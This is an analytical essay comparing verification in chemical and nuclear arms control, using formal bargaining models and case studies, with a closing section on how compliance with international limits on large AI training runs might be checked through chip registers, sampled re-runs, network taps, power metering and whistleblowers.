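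Syria's declaration was incomplete. From 2014 the OPCW raised 26 issues with it and resolved only seven. The Syrian government kept using chemical weapons, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018 (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The inspectors knew for more than a decade that the declaration was probably false, but could not find what was missing. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which had no visible effect on the government.

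The breakthrough on Syria's chemical weapons, as with its hidden uranium, came only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. By June 2026 the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Russia's delegate to the Security Council questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame.

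Syria then declared the finds, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The bombs were apparently empty, since ThePrint describes the August mission as covering unfilled munitions and equipment. The OPCW had restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, 2026, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*).

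Much about Syria's chemical weapons remains unclear even though its government is cooperating. In May the OPCW had information on more than 100 possible weapons sites beyond the 26 that Syria had declared, and had visited just over 20 locations. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he doubted a fully accurate declaration would ever be possible.

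### Cuts that both sides wanted

Two nuclear agreements also lacked verification but had better results than the biological convention. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. Gorbachev promised similar steps eight days later, and Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. These presidential initiatives were parallel promises, made without a treaty, data exchange or inspections. START, by comparison, had taken nine years to negotiate.

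Both governments had good reasons to act alone. Germany had reunified and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so many of the American weapons in Europe could now hit only friendly countries. The Soviet Union was breaking up, with thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across its republics. Moscow wanted them back, and Washington was equally keen to have them under guard. Neither side thought it had time to negotiate inspections.

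The Moscow Treaty of 2002 was a formal treaty of fewer than 500 words. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads, but only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. It did not define which warheads counted or require either side to destroy any. President George W. Bush had already announced the American cut in November 2001, and Russia could not afford to replace its ageing missiles.

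START was still in force, and its inspections and data exchanges supplied much of the missing information, though not how many warheads each missile actually carried. After START expired in December 2009, the two countries had no inspections for 14 months, until New START replaced both agreements. The gap did little harm because neither side had much reason to exceed limits it had chosen for itself.

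### When an unverified promise holds

Governments do sign agreements that they cannot verify. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START scored 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored only about 14 points higher on average than the others, and the researchers think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure provisions on paper. The Antarctic Treaty scored only 17, although it lets its main parties inspect any station on the continent at any time.

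Whether an agreement without inspection restrains anyone depends on what the parties want. In a simple model, a state has a reason to comply if the loss it would suffer if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is greater than its gain from cheating. For an American artillery shell with no useful target, the gain was about zero, so the promise could hold without inspectors. Soviet leaders evidently thought germ weapons worth having. They could expect the chance of being caught to be small, and the loss turned out to be small too, since Western governments responded to Pasechnik's evidence with private pressure and a request for visits.

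How much a breach would endanger the other party also matters. The United States could sign in 1972 without inspection because a Soviet breach would not have left it defenceless. It would probably not have accepted a ban on long-range nuclear missiles without inspection.

CBW Events credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading widely over the past half-century. That may be right, since the ban made the weapons disreputable and gave Western governments a legal basis for confronting Moscow. But many states had little use for biological weapons anyway, and without inspections a small secret programme might never have been discovered.

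A state's interests can also change after it makes a promise. As Russia's conventional forces weakened in the 1990s, its military came to value short-range nuclear weapons more. American officials have since said that Russia did not carry out all the cuts it promised in 1991 and 1992, and they estimate that it still has up to 2,000 such weapons. Russia says it kept its promises. Neither government declared how many of these weapons it had at the start, so there is no agreed figure from which to count the reductions.

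## The features that made nuclear programmes checkable

A state has reason to keep an agreement if it expects to lose more by getting caught than it would gain by cheating. This rule leaves out what else inspectors might learn, which worried Saddam Hussein and the Soviet leadership. Coe and Vaynman built a bargaining model that includes both concerns to explain why states so rarely limit their arms, even though a deal would save each side the cost of arming.

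### Deals without inspections

In each period of the model, one state, the monitor, offers a second state terms on the issues they dispute. The second state can accept the terms and refrain from arming, or accept them and arm in secret, which may take many periods. Once it has the new weapons, everyone knows, and it can demand better terms. If the monitor detects the attempt before then, the deal ends and the two states go back to an arms race, sanctions or war.

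Without inspectors, the monitor has only its spies, satellites and intercepted messages. A deal is then possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- δ is the discount factor: how much a benefit in the next period is worth compared with the same benefit now.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects one period of unsuccessful arming.
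- k is the cost of arming for one period.
- S is the surplus: what the two states together gain from having a deal.
- G is what the arming state gains from the new weapons, compared with its position if the deal collapses before it has them.

The right side is the expected profit from one period of cheating. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose. The monitor can offer at most the whole surplus as a reward for compliance, and it withdraws the reward if an attempt to cheat succeeds or if it detects a failed attempt.

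Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.05, k is 0.1, S is 1 and G is 10. The disputed issues are worth 1 per period in the model, so the whole future is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and the new weapons would bring their owner half of that. The right side is 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.375, and the left side is 0.0475 + 0.9025τ. The monitor must therefore have at least about a 0.36 chance of detecting cheating in each period. At that rate it would catch 87% of persistent cheats before they finished. If G is only 4, the required chance falls to about 0.05, and the monitor needs to catch slightly fewer than half of them in time.

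The required chance of detection also rises with the speed of the programme. If G stays at 4 but the chance of success per period doubles to 0.1, it rises from 0.05 to 0.22. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a state skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring than a beginner. They also argue that a limit of zero weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100, because a few extra bombs matter less to a state that already has 100.

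The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 fit the condition. They limited large warships but did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one "from one source or another".

### Why more access can destroy a deal

Inspectors raise τ, which makes the condition easier to meet. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapons were. If detection were certain, a state that cheated would gain no head start, so the monitor would risk nothing by signing.

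But inspectors may also learn where to aim bombs or whom to recruit for a coup. A deal with inspections therefore has to meet a second condition:

1 + δA − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

A is what the monitor can expect from a war or an arms race against a state open to inspection. N is what the arming state can expect once it has the new weapons, and C is what it can expect without them after the deal collapses.

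The left side adds up what each state could get by abandoning the deal. The monitor could use what the inspectors have learned and attack in the next period. The arming state could take this period's benefits, expel the inspectors and start arming openly. A deal must give each state at least as much as it would get by leaving. If the left side is larger than the total on the right, no terms can satisfy both.

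In the example with a gain of 10, suppose N is 18, C is 8 and the monitor can expect 11 without a deal. The second condition then holds only if A is at most about 11.6. If inspections would raise the monitor's prospects in a war from 11 to 12, no deal is possible, even if the inspectors detected every violation.

In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because officials feared inspectors would reveal that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. A treaty became possible after American negotiators worked out how to monitor a single missile factory with a sensor that revealed little about permitted missiles.

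In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state refuses inspectors to protect its prospects in a war, even when everyone already knows that it is arming. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a secret programme than American officials assumed in Iraq's case, but it is still some evidence, because a state with hidden weapons would also refuse.

The model's weakness is that nobody can measure A in advance. If scholars judged the trade-off severe whenever talks failed, no case could count against the theory. Coe and Vaynman mostly avoid this by quoting what officials wrote at the time, but they have far fewer internal Soviet documents than British or American ones.

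### Twenty-four technologies

To find out which technologies make the trade-off severe, Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. They split those that changed greatly over time into periods, which gave 29 cases.

They graded each case high or low on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how factories make it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is riskier for the host, because inspectors checking one use are likely to see others.

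| | Used in few places | Used in many places |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian use** | 2 cases: long-range rockets since 1970 and early satellites. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none. |
| **Hard to tell from civilian use** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, either narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, without inspections. |

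Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is found in few places. In 1963 American intelligence judged the early stages of a plutonium programme "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Inspectors therefore have to go inside the plants. States could tolerate this because nuclear plants are separate from other industries and military bases, so an inspector in an enrichment hall learns almost nothing about the host's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider security concerns. They also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

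Arms control for satellites became harder as the technology changed. In the 1960s American intelligence was confident that it could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and a 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections of satellites. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and satellites had many more military and commercial uses. The superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 but failed to agree on one. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about American satellites.

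### Where the grades are open to dispute

Vaynman and Volpe describe chemical and biological weapons in much the same way, as used only by specialised military units but related to civilian industries that reach into much of the economy. Yet they classify chemical technology as used in few places and modern biotechnology as used in many. If they classified both as used in many places, the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectors would be a clear exception to their theory. Classifying both as used in few would imply that states should have been able to tolerate biological inspections, and the failure of the 2001 protocol would need another explanation.

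Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are easier to tell apart from inside a facility than from outside. A centrifuge hall looks the same from a satellite whether it enriches uranium for reactors or for weapons. An inspector inside can measure the enrichment, and uranium at 90% has few civilian uses. Inspectors have no comparable measurement to make in a biological laboratory. Giving both technologies the same low grade hides this difference, which probably explains much of why inspection works for nuclear technology and not for biology.

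Nuclear inspections are also more likely to reveal other secrets when inspectors search for hidden plants, which may take them to army bases or palaces, than when they visit declared civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Vaynman and Volpe cite an Iranian lawmaker who linked inspections to "sabotage and infiltration", and note that the complaint was only about nuclear sites. But a government that fears an attack on its nuclear sites gains little from knowing that inspectors will see nothing else, and the bombing of Iran in 2025 and 2026 made that fear reasonable.

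A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed to limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the fact that, by the late 1960s, missiles were going into silos while space launchers stayed on open pads. Both changes happened in the same decade, so we cannot tell from this case alone whether better monitoring or the change in how missiles were based mattered more.

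The study covers only weapons and the systems that carry them, so it leaves out technologies such as semiconductors and high-performance computers. Vaynman and Volpe would have graded both as widely used, with military uses that are hard to tell from civilian ones. They say that including such cases would overstate the support for their theory, because states had little interest in limiting these technologies by agreement in the first place.

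### Seven features

The nuclear cases suggest a more detailed list of features that make a programme checkable. For each feature, the table gives a case where it helped and one where it was weak or did not help.

| Feature | Supported by | Strained by |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce input that inspectors can measure | Iran's enriched uranium before June 2025 | Large reprocessing plants, where measurement error can exceed a bomb's worth |
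| Large or slow facilities | Missile silos under SALT I | North Korea's centrifuge hall |
| A physical signal that the violator cannot fully suppress | North Korea's nuclear tests | The tremor at Lop Nur |
| A clear line between permitted and forbidden | The ban on the SS-20 missile | The 9M729, whose range no photograph could show |
| Inspection that reveals little else | Neutron counts on missile canisters | Saddam Hussein's palaces |
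| Few suppliers | The centrifuge parts seized at Taranto | Iraq's calutrons, built largely from uncontrolled goods |
| Time to respond | The radar near Krasnoyarsk | North Korea's plutonium, 1992 to 1994 |

Most of these features raise the monitor's chance of detection. Slow facilities also lower the chance that a period of cheating succeeds, so weaker detection is enough. Inspection that reveals little beyond what it checks keeps A low in the second condition. Time to respond matters because, in the model, the monitor reacts in the next period, and governments seldom react that quickly.

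No nuclear programme had all seven features, but one feature can partly make up for the lack of another. Centrifuge halls are small, but they need uranium that inspectors can measure and parts that investigators can trace. If three independent methods each have a 15% chance of detecting cheating in a period, together they have a 39% chance, which exceeds the 36% required in the example. Two such methods would have a 28% chance, which is not enough.

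A feature may also be of little use without the others. The Soviet germ weapons programme had very large plants, but their size did not reveal their purpose because they looked like drug factories.

How easily an agreement can be checked depends largely on which activity it restricts. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium with a ban on turning them into bombs. Production usually takes a few large plants and a long time. Bomb-making is quick, small in scale and easy to disguise as work on conventional explosives, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. Negotiators have often chosen to restrict the part of a programme they could check, as they did with atmospheric tests in 1963 and missile launchers in 1972.

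The list's obvious weakness is that it comes from the same cases that illustrate it. Chemical weapons provide a partial test of it from outside the nuclear field, because making them takes large, traceable quantities of ingredients, and states did accept inspectors.

### Whether politics explains more than technology

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and explains their timing by domestic politics. She argues that a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest makes other governments less sure what a state will do. With that uncertainty, friendly states may put an informal understanding in writing and add light reporting. Rivals that had expected each other to cheat may now think a deal is worth the risk, provided it includes intrusive monitoring.

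Suppose a state gains 2 from a deal if its rival complies and loses 5 if the rival cheats, and that inspections would cut that loss to 1. If the state is 90% sure that its rival will cheat, the deal has an expected value of −4.3 without inspections and −0.7 with them, so the state refuses either way. At 50%, the values are −1.5 and +0.5, so it signs only with inspections. The state doesn't have to trust its rival to sign, but it does have to be less certain that the rival will cheat.

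Vaynman's main example is the INF Treaty. In late 1986 Soviet advisers were trying to work out what President Reagan's falling popularity meant, and in September 1987 American officials were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. The missiles were much the same as in 1983, when earlier talks failed, so a change in missile technology cannot explain the treaty. But leaders change far more often than states sign arms control agreements, so political upheaval can at most make an agreement more likely.

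Others put politics first for different reasons. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that discussing verification is useful only once governments want to bargain, and that no great power now fears the consequences of having no agreement enough to want to bargain. Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that no meaningful agreement is possible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when states need it least.

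Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that states have reached agreements when relations were bad as well as when they were good. Their example is the Soviet Union, which signed the INF Treaty while its Krasnoyarsk radar was violating the ABM Treaty. Relations were already improving by 1987, so the example is less striking than they suggest, but it is still evidence against the claim that rivals can never agree on anything important.

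Events in 1979 are better evidence that technology matters. In June the superpowers signed SALT II, which limited missiles, while they were making no progress on anti-satellite weapons. Political relations were the same in both sets of talks, but missiles were much easier to tell from civilian rockets than anti-satellite weapons were from other spacecraft. The comparison is imperfect, because the two governments may have wanted one agreement more than the other. Together with the INF case, it suggests that politics largely determines when states will negotiate, and that technology limits what they can agree on.

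Politics also affects how states see the technical risks. Coe and Vaynman report that in the mid-1980s Soviet political leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders then thought inspectors would do less harm, even though the missile factories had not changed.

A state that has lost a war may have no choice but to accept inspections. After 1918 Germany had to allow surprise visits that no undefeated power would have accepted. Allied inspectors searched its factories for arms production, although many of the machines could make both weapons and civilian goods. According to a historian whom Vaynman and Volpe cite, one firm disguised its artillery production as railway work.

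### What happens after detection

Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) summarises the article in which he developed this point. Ikle doubted that world opinion would hurt a violator for long. He also thought the injured state would have to do more than restore the military balance, because otherwise the violator would be no worse off than if it had never signed. He wanted the injured state to show that it would build up its forces beyond that point, despite the cost.

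The bargaining model supports part of Ikle's worry. If governments punish only half of the violations they detect, the required chance of detection in the first example rises from 0.36 to 0.73. If they punish fewer than about 36%, even certain detection is not enough. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, the punishment can be just the end of the deal. That deters a state that values the deal's benefits, so Ikle's worry applies mainly to agreements that offer the violator little.

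Roberts found that governments had gained new tools since 1961, including permanent bodies to handle complaints, better-designed sanctions and a larger role for the Security Council. He also saw that when a treaty has many members, some may take little interest in cheating that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern states had largely ignored North Korea's violations, and East Asian states had largely ignored Iraq's. Egel and Vaynman recommended building penalties into agreements so that states could punish a violation without ending the deal, and gave the automatic return of sanctions on Iran as an example. When European governments used that procedure in 2025, Russia and China rejected the result, so a penalty written into a deal still depends on powerful states agreeing to apply it.

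This is a serious objection to relying on detection alone, but detection is still useful. Governments can punish a violation only if they know about it, and an injured state that learns of one early can at least strengthen its own defences.

### Methods that took decades to develop

Many of the features in the list were much less obvious when governments began to negotiate. According to a history by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, the use of satellite photography to check agreements was first explored in discussions that followed a Geneva conference in late 1958. The first treaty to rely on it came 14 years later. An analyst who drew up the list in 1959 might well have called underground tests uncheckable, because the only accepted way of telling them from earthquakes worked poorly. So it would be a mistake to call a newer technology uncheckable just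 because nobody has yet found a good way to check it.

Research can only find differences that exist. Explosions and earthquakes move rock in different ways, and enriched uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify. In the half-century since the Biological Weapons Convention, nobody has found an equally clear physical difference between a germ kept for vaccine research and the same germ kept for a weapon.

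Several of the best nuclear verification methods improved only after states had let foreigners in. American seismologists needed data from inside the Soviet Union to settle how large its tests were, and the IAEA learned what particle samples could reveal by taking them in Iraq. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could learn by practice in this way. Governments that wait for reliable methods before agreeing to any access may therefore never get those methods.

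## Large-scale AI training: which of these features it shares

Governments have not agreed on any international limit on AI training, so nobody has had to check compliance with one. Researchers have proposed methods for doing so, but nobody has the practical experience with them that weapons inspectors gained in Iraq and at the Votkinsk missile factory.

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, then adjusts them further so it can carry out tasks. Developers measure the size of a training run in compute, the number of calculations it takes. Our World in Data, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest known training run at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It notes that about half of the notable models, including many of the newest,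 have no estimate.

### What an agreement could limit

The simplest rule would ban training runs above a certain size. Another would ban dangerous abilities. Baker, for example, imagines requiring developers to stop training once a model reaches a set score on a test of hacking skill. States could also restrict uses, such as letting a model control weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that restricts both the scale of training and dangerous research.

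How a model is used is the hardest thing to check, because some uses may need few chips and take place inside armed forces. Inspectors can test a model's abilities, but only if the developer doesn't substitute a weaker model. Large-scale training needs equipment big enough for inspectors to count, so most proposals start with chips and data centres, even when the main worry is what a model can do.

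*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the verification work is the same whatever rule an agreement sets. Inspectors have to find out which models, data and code the chips ran, and can then run whatever tests the agreement requires. They have to confirm that developers have described their declared work accurately and that nobody is doing undeclared work in a known or hidden data centre. The IAEA has the same two jobs with nuclear material. The proposal covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and it leaves open whether a limit on size would reduce the danger.

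### Chips compared with enriched uranium

AI chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to make. A few companies design the leading chips, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes most of them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nobody can order an advanced chip in pieces from dozens of small workshops, as Khan's network could with centrifuges. The weak point in tracking chips is China, which is building its own chip industry and could leave some of the output off any register.

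Inspectors could learn less from an AI chip than from nuclear material. A speck of uranium still shows its enrichment level decades later, but a chip keeps no trace of its past work. The same chip could forecast the weather one day and train a forbidden model the next. Enrichment plants also have few customers, whereas banks, hospitals and armed forces all use AI chips. By the standards of the 24-technology study, AI chips are both widely used and hard to tell from civilian equipment, the combination that has produced the fewest agreements.

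Size is more helpful, at least for now. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 achieved in practice, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 32,000 chips for three months and draws about 45 megawatts. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which is more than the 30 megawatts given off by a reactor that makes 8 kg of plutonium a year. But this heat shows only that there is a data centre. A forbidden run at a declared site that draws a gigawatt would account for less than 5% of the site's power.

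Building a data centre takes much longer than training a model in it. Once the chips are in place, a forbidden training run might last only three months, so inspectors would have few chances to discover it before it finished.

AI also has nothing like a test explosion. A developer can test a finished model on the chips that trained it, and nobody outside the building will notice. The trained model is even harder to control than the training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, and anyone who has the file can copy it perfectly. This makes a model more like a vial of bacteria than a stock of plutonium, since destroying the known copies doesn't show that none remain.

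The number of operations is a less clear dividing line than it looks, because it only partly tracks what a model can do. Other single measures have the same problem. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that this measure does not account for the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities. A limit on loss would not have distinguished between them, and could push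 developers to do more reinforcement learning instead.

Inspectors in a data centre would also be close to much that they have no need to see, including customers' data and perhaps military work. The model weights are the most serious concern because an inspector who copied them would have the whole product, whereas one who visits a centrifuge hall can't leave with the enriched uranium.

Even the location of a data centre may be sensitive. Fujimoto and Benz describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. A state that expects sabotage has a reason to keep its data centres off any list, much as Iran now has a reason not to say where its uranium is.

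### Registers and random checks

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out one of the first detailed designs for checking AI training. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would check that the record explained the snapshots and re-run parts of it. They would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. Baker took up this approach the same year and compared its demands with what states had accepted in nuclear arms control.

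A chip register would work like New START's list of missiles, each with its own identifier. Suppose a state has registered a million chips and secretly moved 32,000 of them. Inspectors who ask to see 100 chips, chosen at random by serial number, have a 96% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only 880 are missing, the chance is 8%, and inspectors would have to check about 3,400 chips to raise it to 95%. This seems manageable, since one visit to a data centre could cover hundreds of chips. For comparison, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari.

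Accounting for missing chips is harder. Chips burn out and owners scrap them, so a state could say that 880 chips went to a recycler. It could provide paperwork, but inspectors could not examine chips that no longer exist. The register would also omit chips sold before it began unless owners declared them. Inspectors in Iran face the same difficulty with centrifuges made after February 2021.

### Re-running a sample of the work

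Inspectors who find a developer's chips still need to check what the chips computed. They could divide the developer's record of the training run into segments and repeat some of them on computers they trust. Each segment starts from one saved version of the model and should end at the next. Suppose there are 10,000 segments and the developer has falsified 100. Inspectors who repeat 300 at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment, and they use only 3% of the original computation.

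An exact match is difficult to get because chips round their results and the order in which they add numbers can vary, so two honest runs may differ slightly. Inspectors have to allow for some difference, and a developer may try to hide something within that allowance. The developer also writes the code and chooses the data, and might design both so that a partial re-run looks innocent. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, and it has no close nuclear parallel. Researchers have tested parts of this method on small models, but not against a government that is trying to fool them.

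A developer could also cheat by keeping a correct record of one job and leaving out a second. Inspectors therefore need an independent estimate of the total computing done at a site. They could measure the site's power use, since busy chips draw more power than idle ones, and compare the result with the declared work. Nuclear safeguards inspectors do the same accounting for plutonium, using kilograms instead of computing operations. Power meters exist, but nobody can yet reliably convert their readings into operations for every kind of work.

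Network taps, which are devices placed on the cables between chips, would give more detail. Chips that train a large model have to exchange results constantly, and a tap could record some of this traffic. A small, guarded computer that both sides trust would then compare the recording with the declared job and report only whether they match. Inspectors would learn little else, just as an information barrier for warheads shows them only a red or green light.

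The chips themselves could keep the record. Many already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only approved software, and some have Confidential Computing, which protects data during processing and can confirm what program is running. Companies use these features to guard against ordinary hackers, but a government would need much stronger proof that neither a rival nor the chip's supplier had built in a way around them. Inspectors could cut open a randomly chosen chip and compare its circuits with the published design, but Baker and colleagues list this comparison among the problems researchers still have to solve.

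### Finding what nobody declared

None of these devices would help with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Satellites can photograph a large data centre during construction, along with its cooling equipment and electrical substation. They are less useful if the owner puts the chips in an old factory that already has a large power supply, much as North Korea put centrifuges in a disused fuel workshop. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement.

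Detecting secret AI training would depend more on people. Intelligence services could recruit sources or intercept messages, inspectors could interview staff, and an agreement could protect and reward whistleblowers. If a secret project employed 200 people, each with a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 63%. With 20 people, it would be about 10%. Both figures depend on the assumption that each person decides independently. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason to doubt that assumption, because its scale stayed hidden for years despite its huge staff.

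The proposal's six layers are chip features, network taps, power and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Its case for combining them is sound if the layers are independent. If each had a 30% chance of exposing a forbidden run, together they would have an 88% chance. But whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the same staff, so a loyal or frightened workforce would defeat both. The layers that rely on people are also the only ones ready for use. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until substantial research has been done.

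| Method | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Familiar from nuclear accounting, but no international register exists |
| Security features in chips | Some in everyday commercial use, none proven against a hostile state |
| Re-running samples | Researchers have tested parts on small models |
| Network taps | Designs; suitable devices and analysis still needed |
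| Power measurement | Meters exist; the method for turning readings into operations is unfinished |
| Satellite search | In use, but weak against small or disguised sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Ready in principle; effectiveness unknown |
| Outside evaluators inside a company | Anthropic began working with them in 2026 |

### When the same result needs fewer chips

The strongest objection to all of this is that a limit on compute restricts AI capabilities less as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about sixfold a year. If that continues, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ / 6², or about 3 × 10²⁴, in two years. The table applies this rate to the 32,000-chip example but assumes the chips get no faster, so it understates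 the problem.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for a three-month run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,300 | 7 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 880 | 1.2 MW |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.2 MW |

A site that uses 45 megawatts is hard to hide for long, but one that uses 1.2 megawatts would fit in an ordinary office building or factory. Nuclear inspectors have never seen sites shrink this quickly. Centrifuges made enrichment plants much smaller, but that took decades, and a bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

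Accounting also has the same weakness as at large reprocessing plants, where a small unaccounted share of the total can be a significant amount. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year. If inspectors could not account for 6% of them, the gap would be about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is less than one run of 10²⁶, but enough for 27 of the smaller runs that might give the same result two years from now.

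On 4 December 2026, according to Radar Digital, Kaplan, of Anthropic, said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that outsiders generally overestimated the company's training compute and that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. Companies usually keep such figures secret, so other governments would have had to rely on the mistaken estimates. Such errors can last for years, as the Air Force's overestimates of Soviet test yields did.

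On the forum LessWrong the next day, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied more cautiously that "most" models could leave out the strongest ones, and guessed that a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations even with the latest methods. His figures are also an outsider's estimates, and if they are right, the problem would still arrive a year or so later.

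A small, hidden project might not benefit from all these gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements help mainly in large runs. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If many gains are like this, the compute needed for a given result would fall more slowly for someone restricted to small runs. Developers might also find fewer improvements if an agreement stopped them from testing ideas at full scale. The public data aren't good enough to estimate the size of either effect.

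### Four replies and what they cost

Governments could lower the threshold as methods improve, but they would have to cut it about sixfold every year to keep it tied to the same result. Baker noted in 2023 that a threshold would need updating for this reason. Anthropic has supported a threshold of 10²⁵ for American rules since June 2026, and McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, IT之家 reports. Each cut would burden the developers it newly brings under the rules. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a cutoff of 10²⁵ is about 100 times below the largest models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His objection gets stronger with each cut. After three years at this rate, inspectors would be interested in groups of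 150 chips, which many universities and ordinary firms own.

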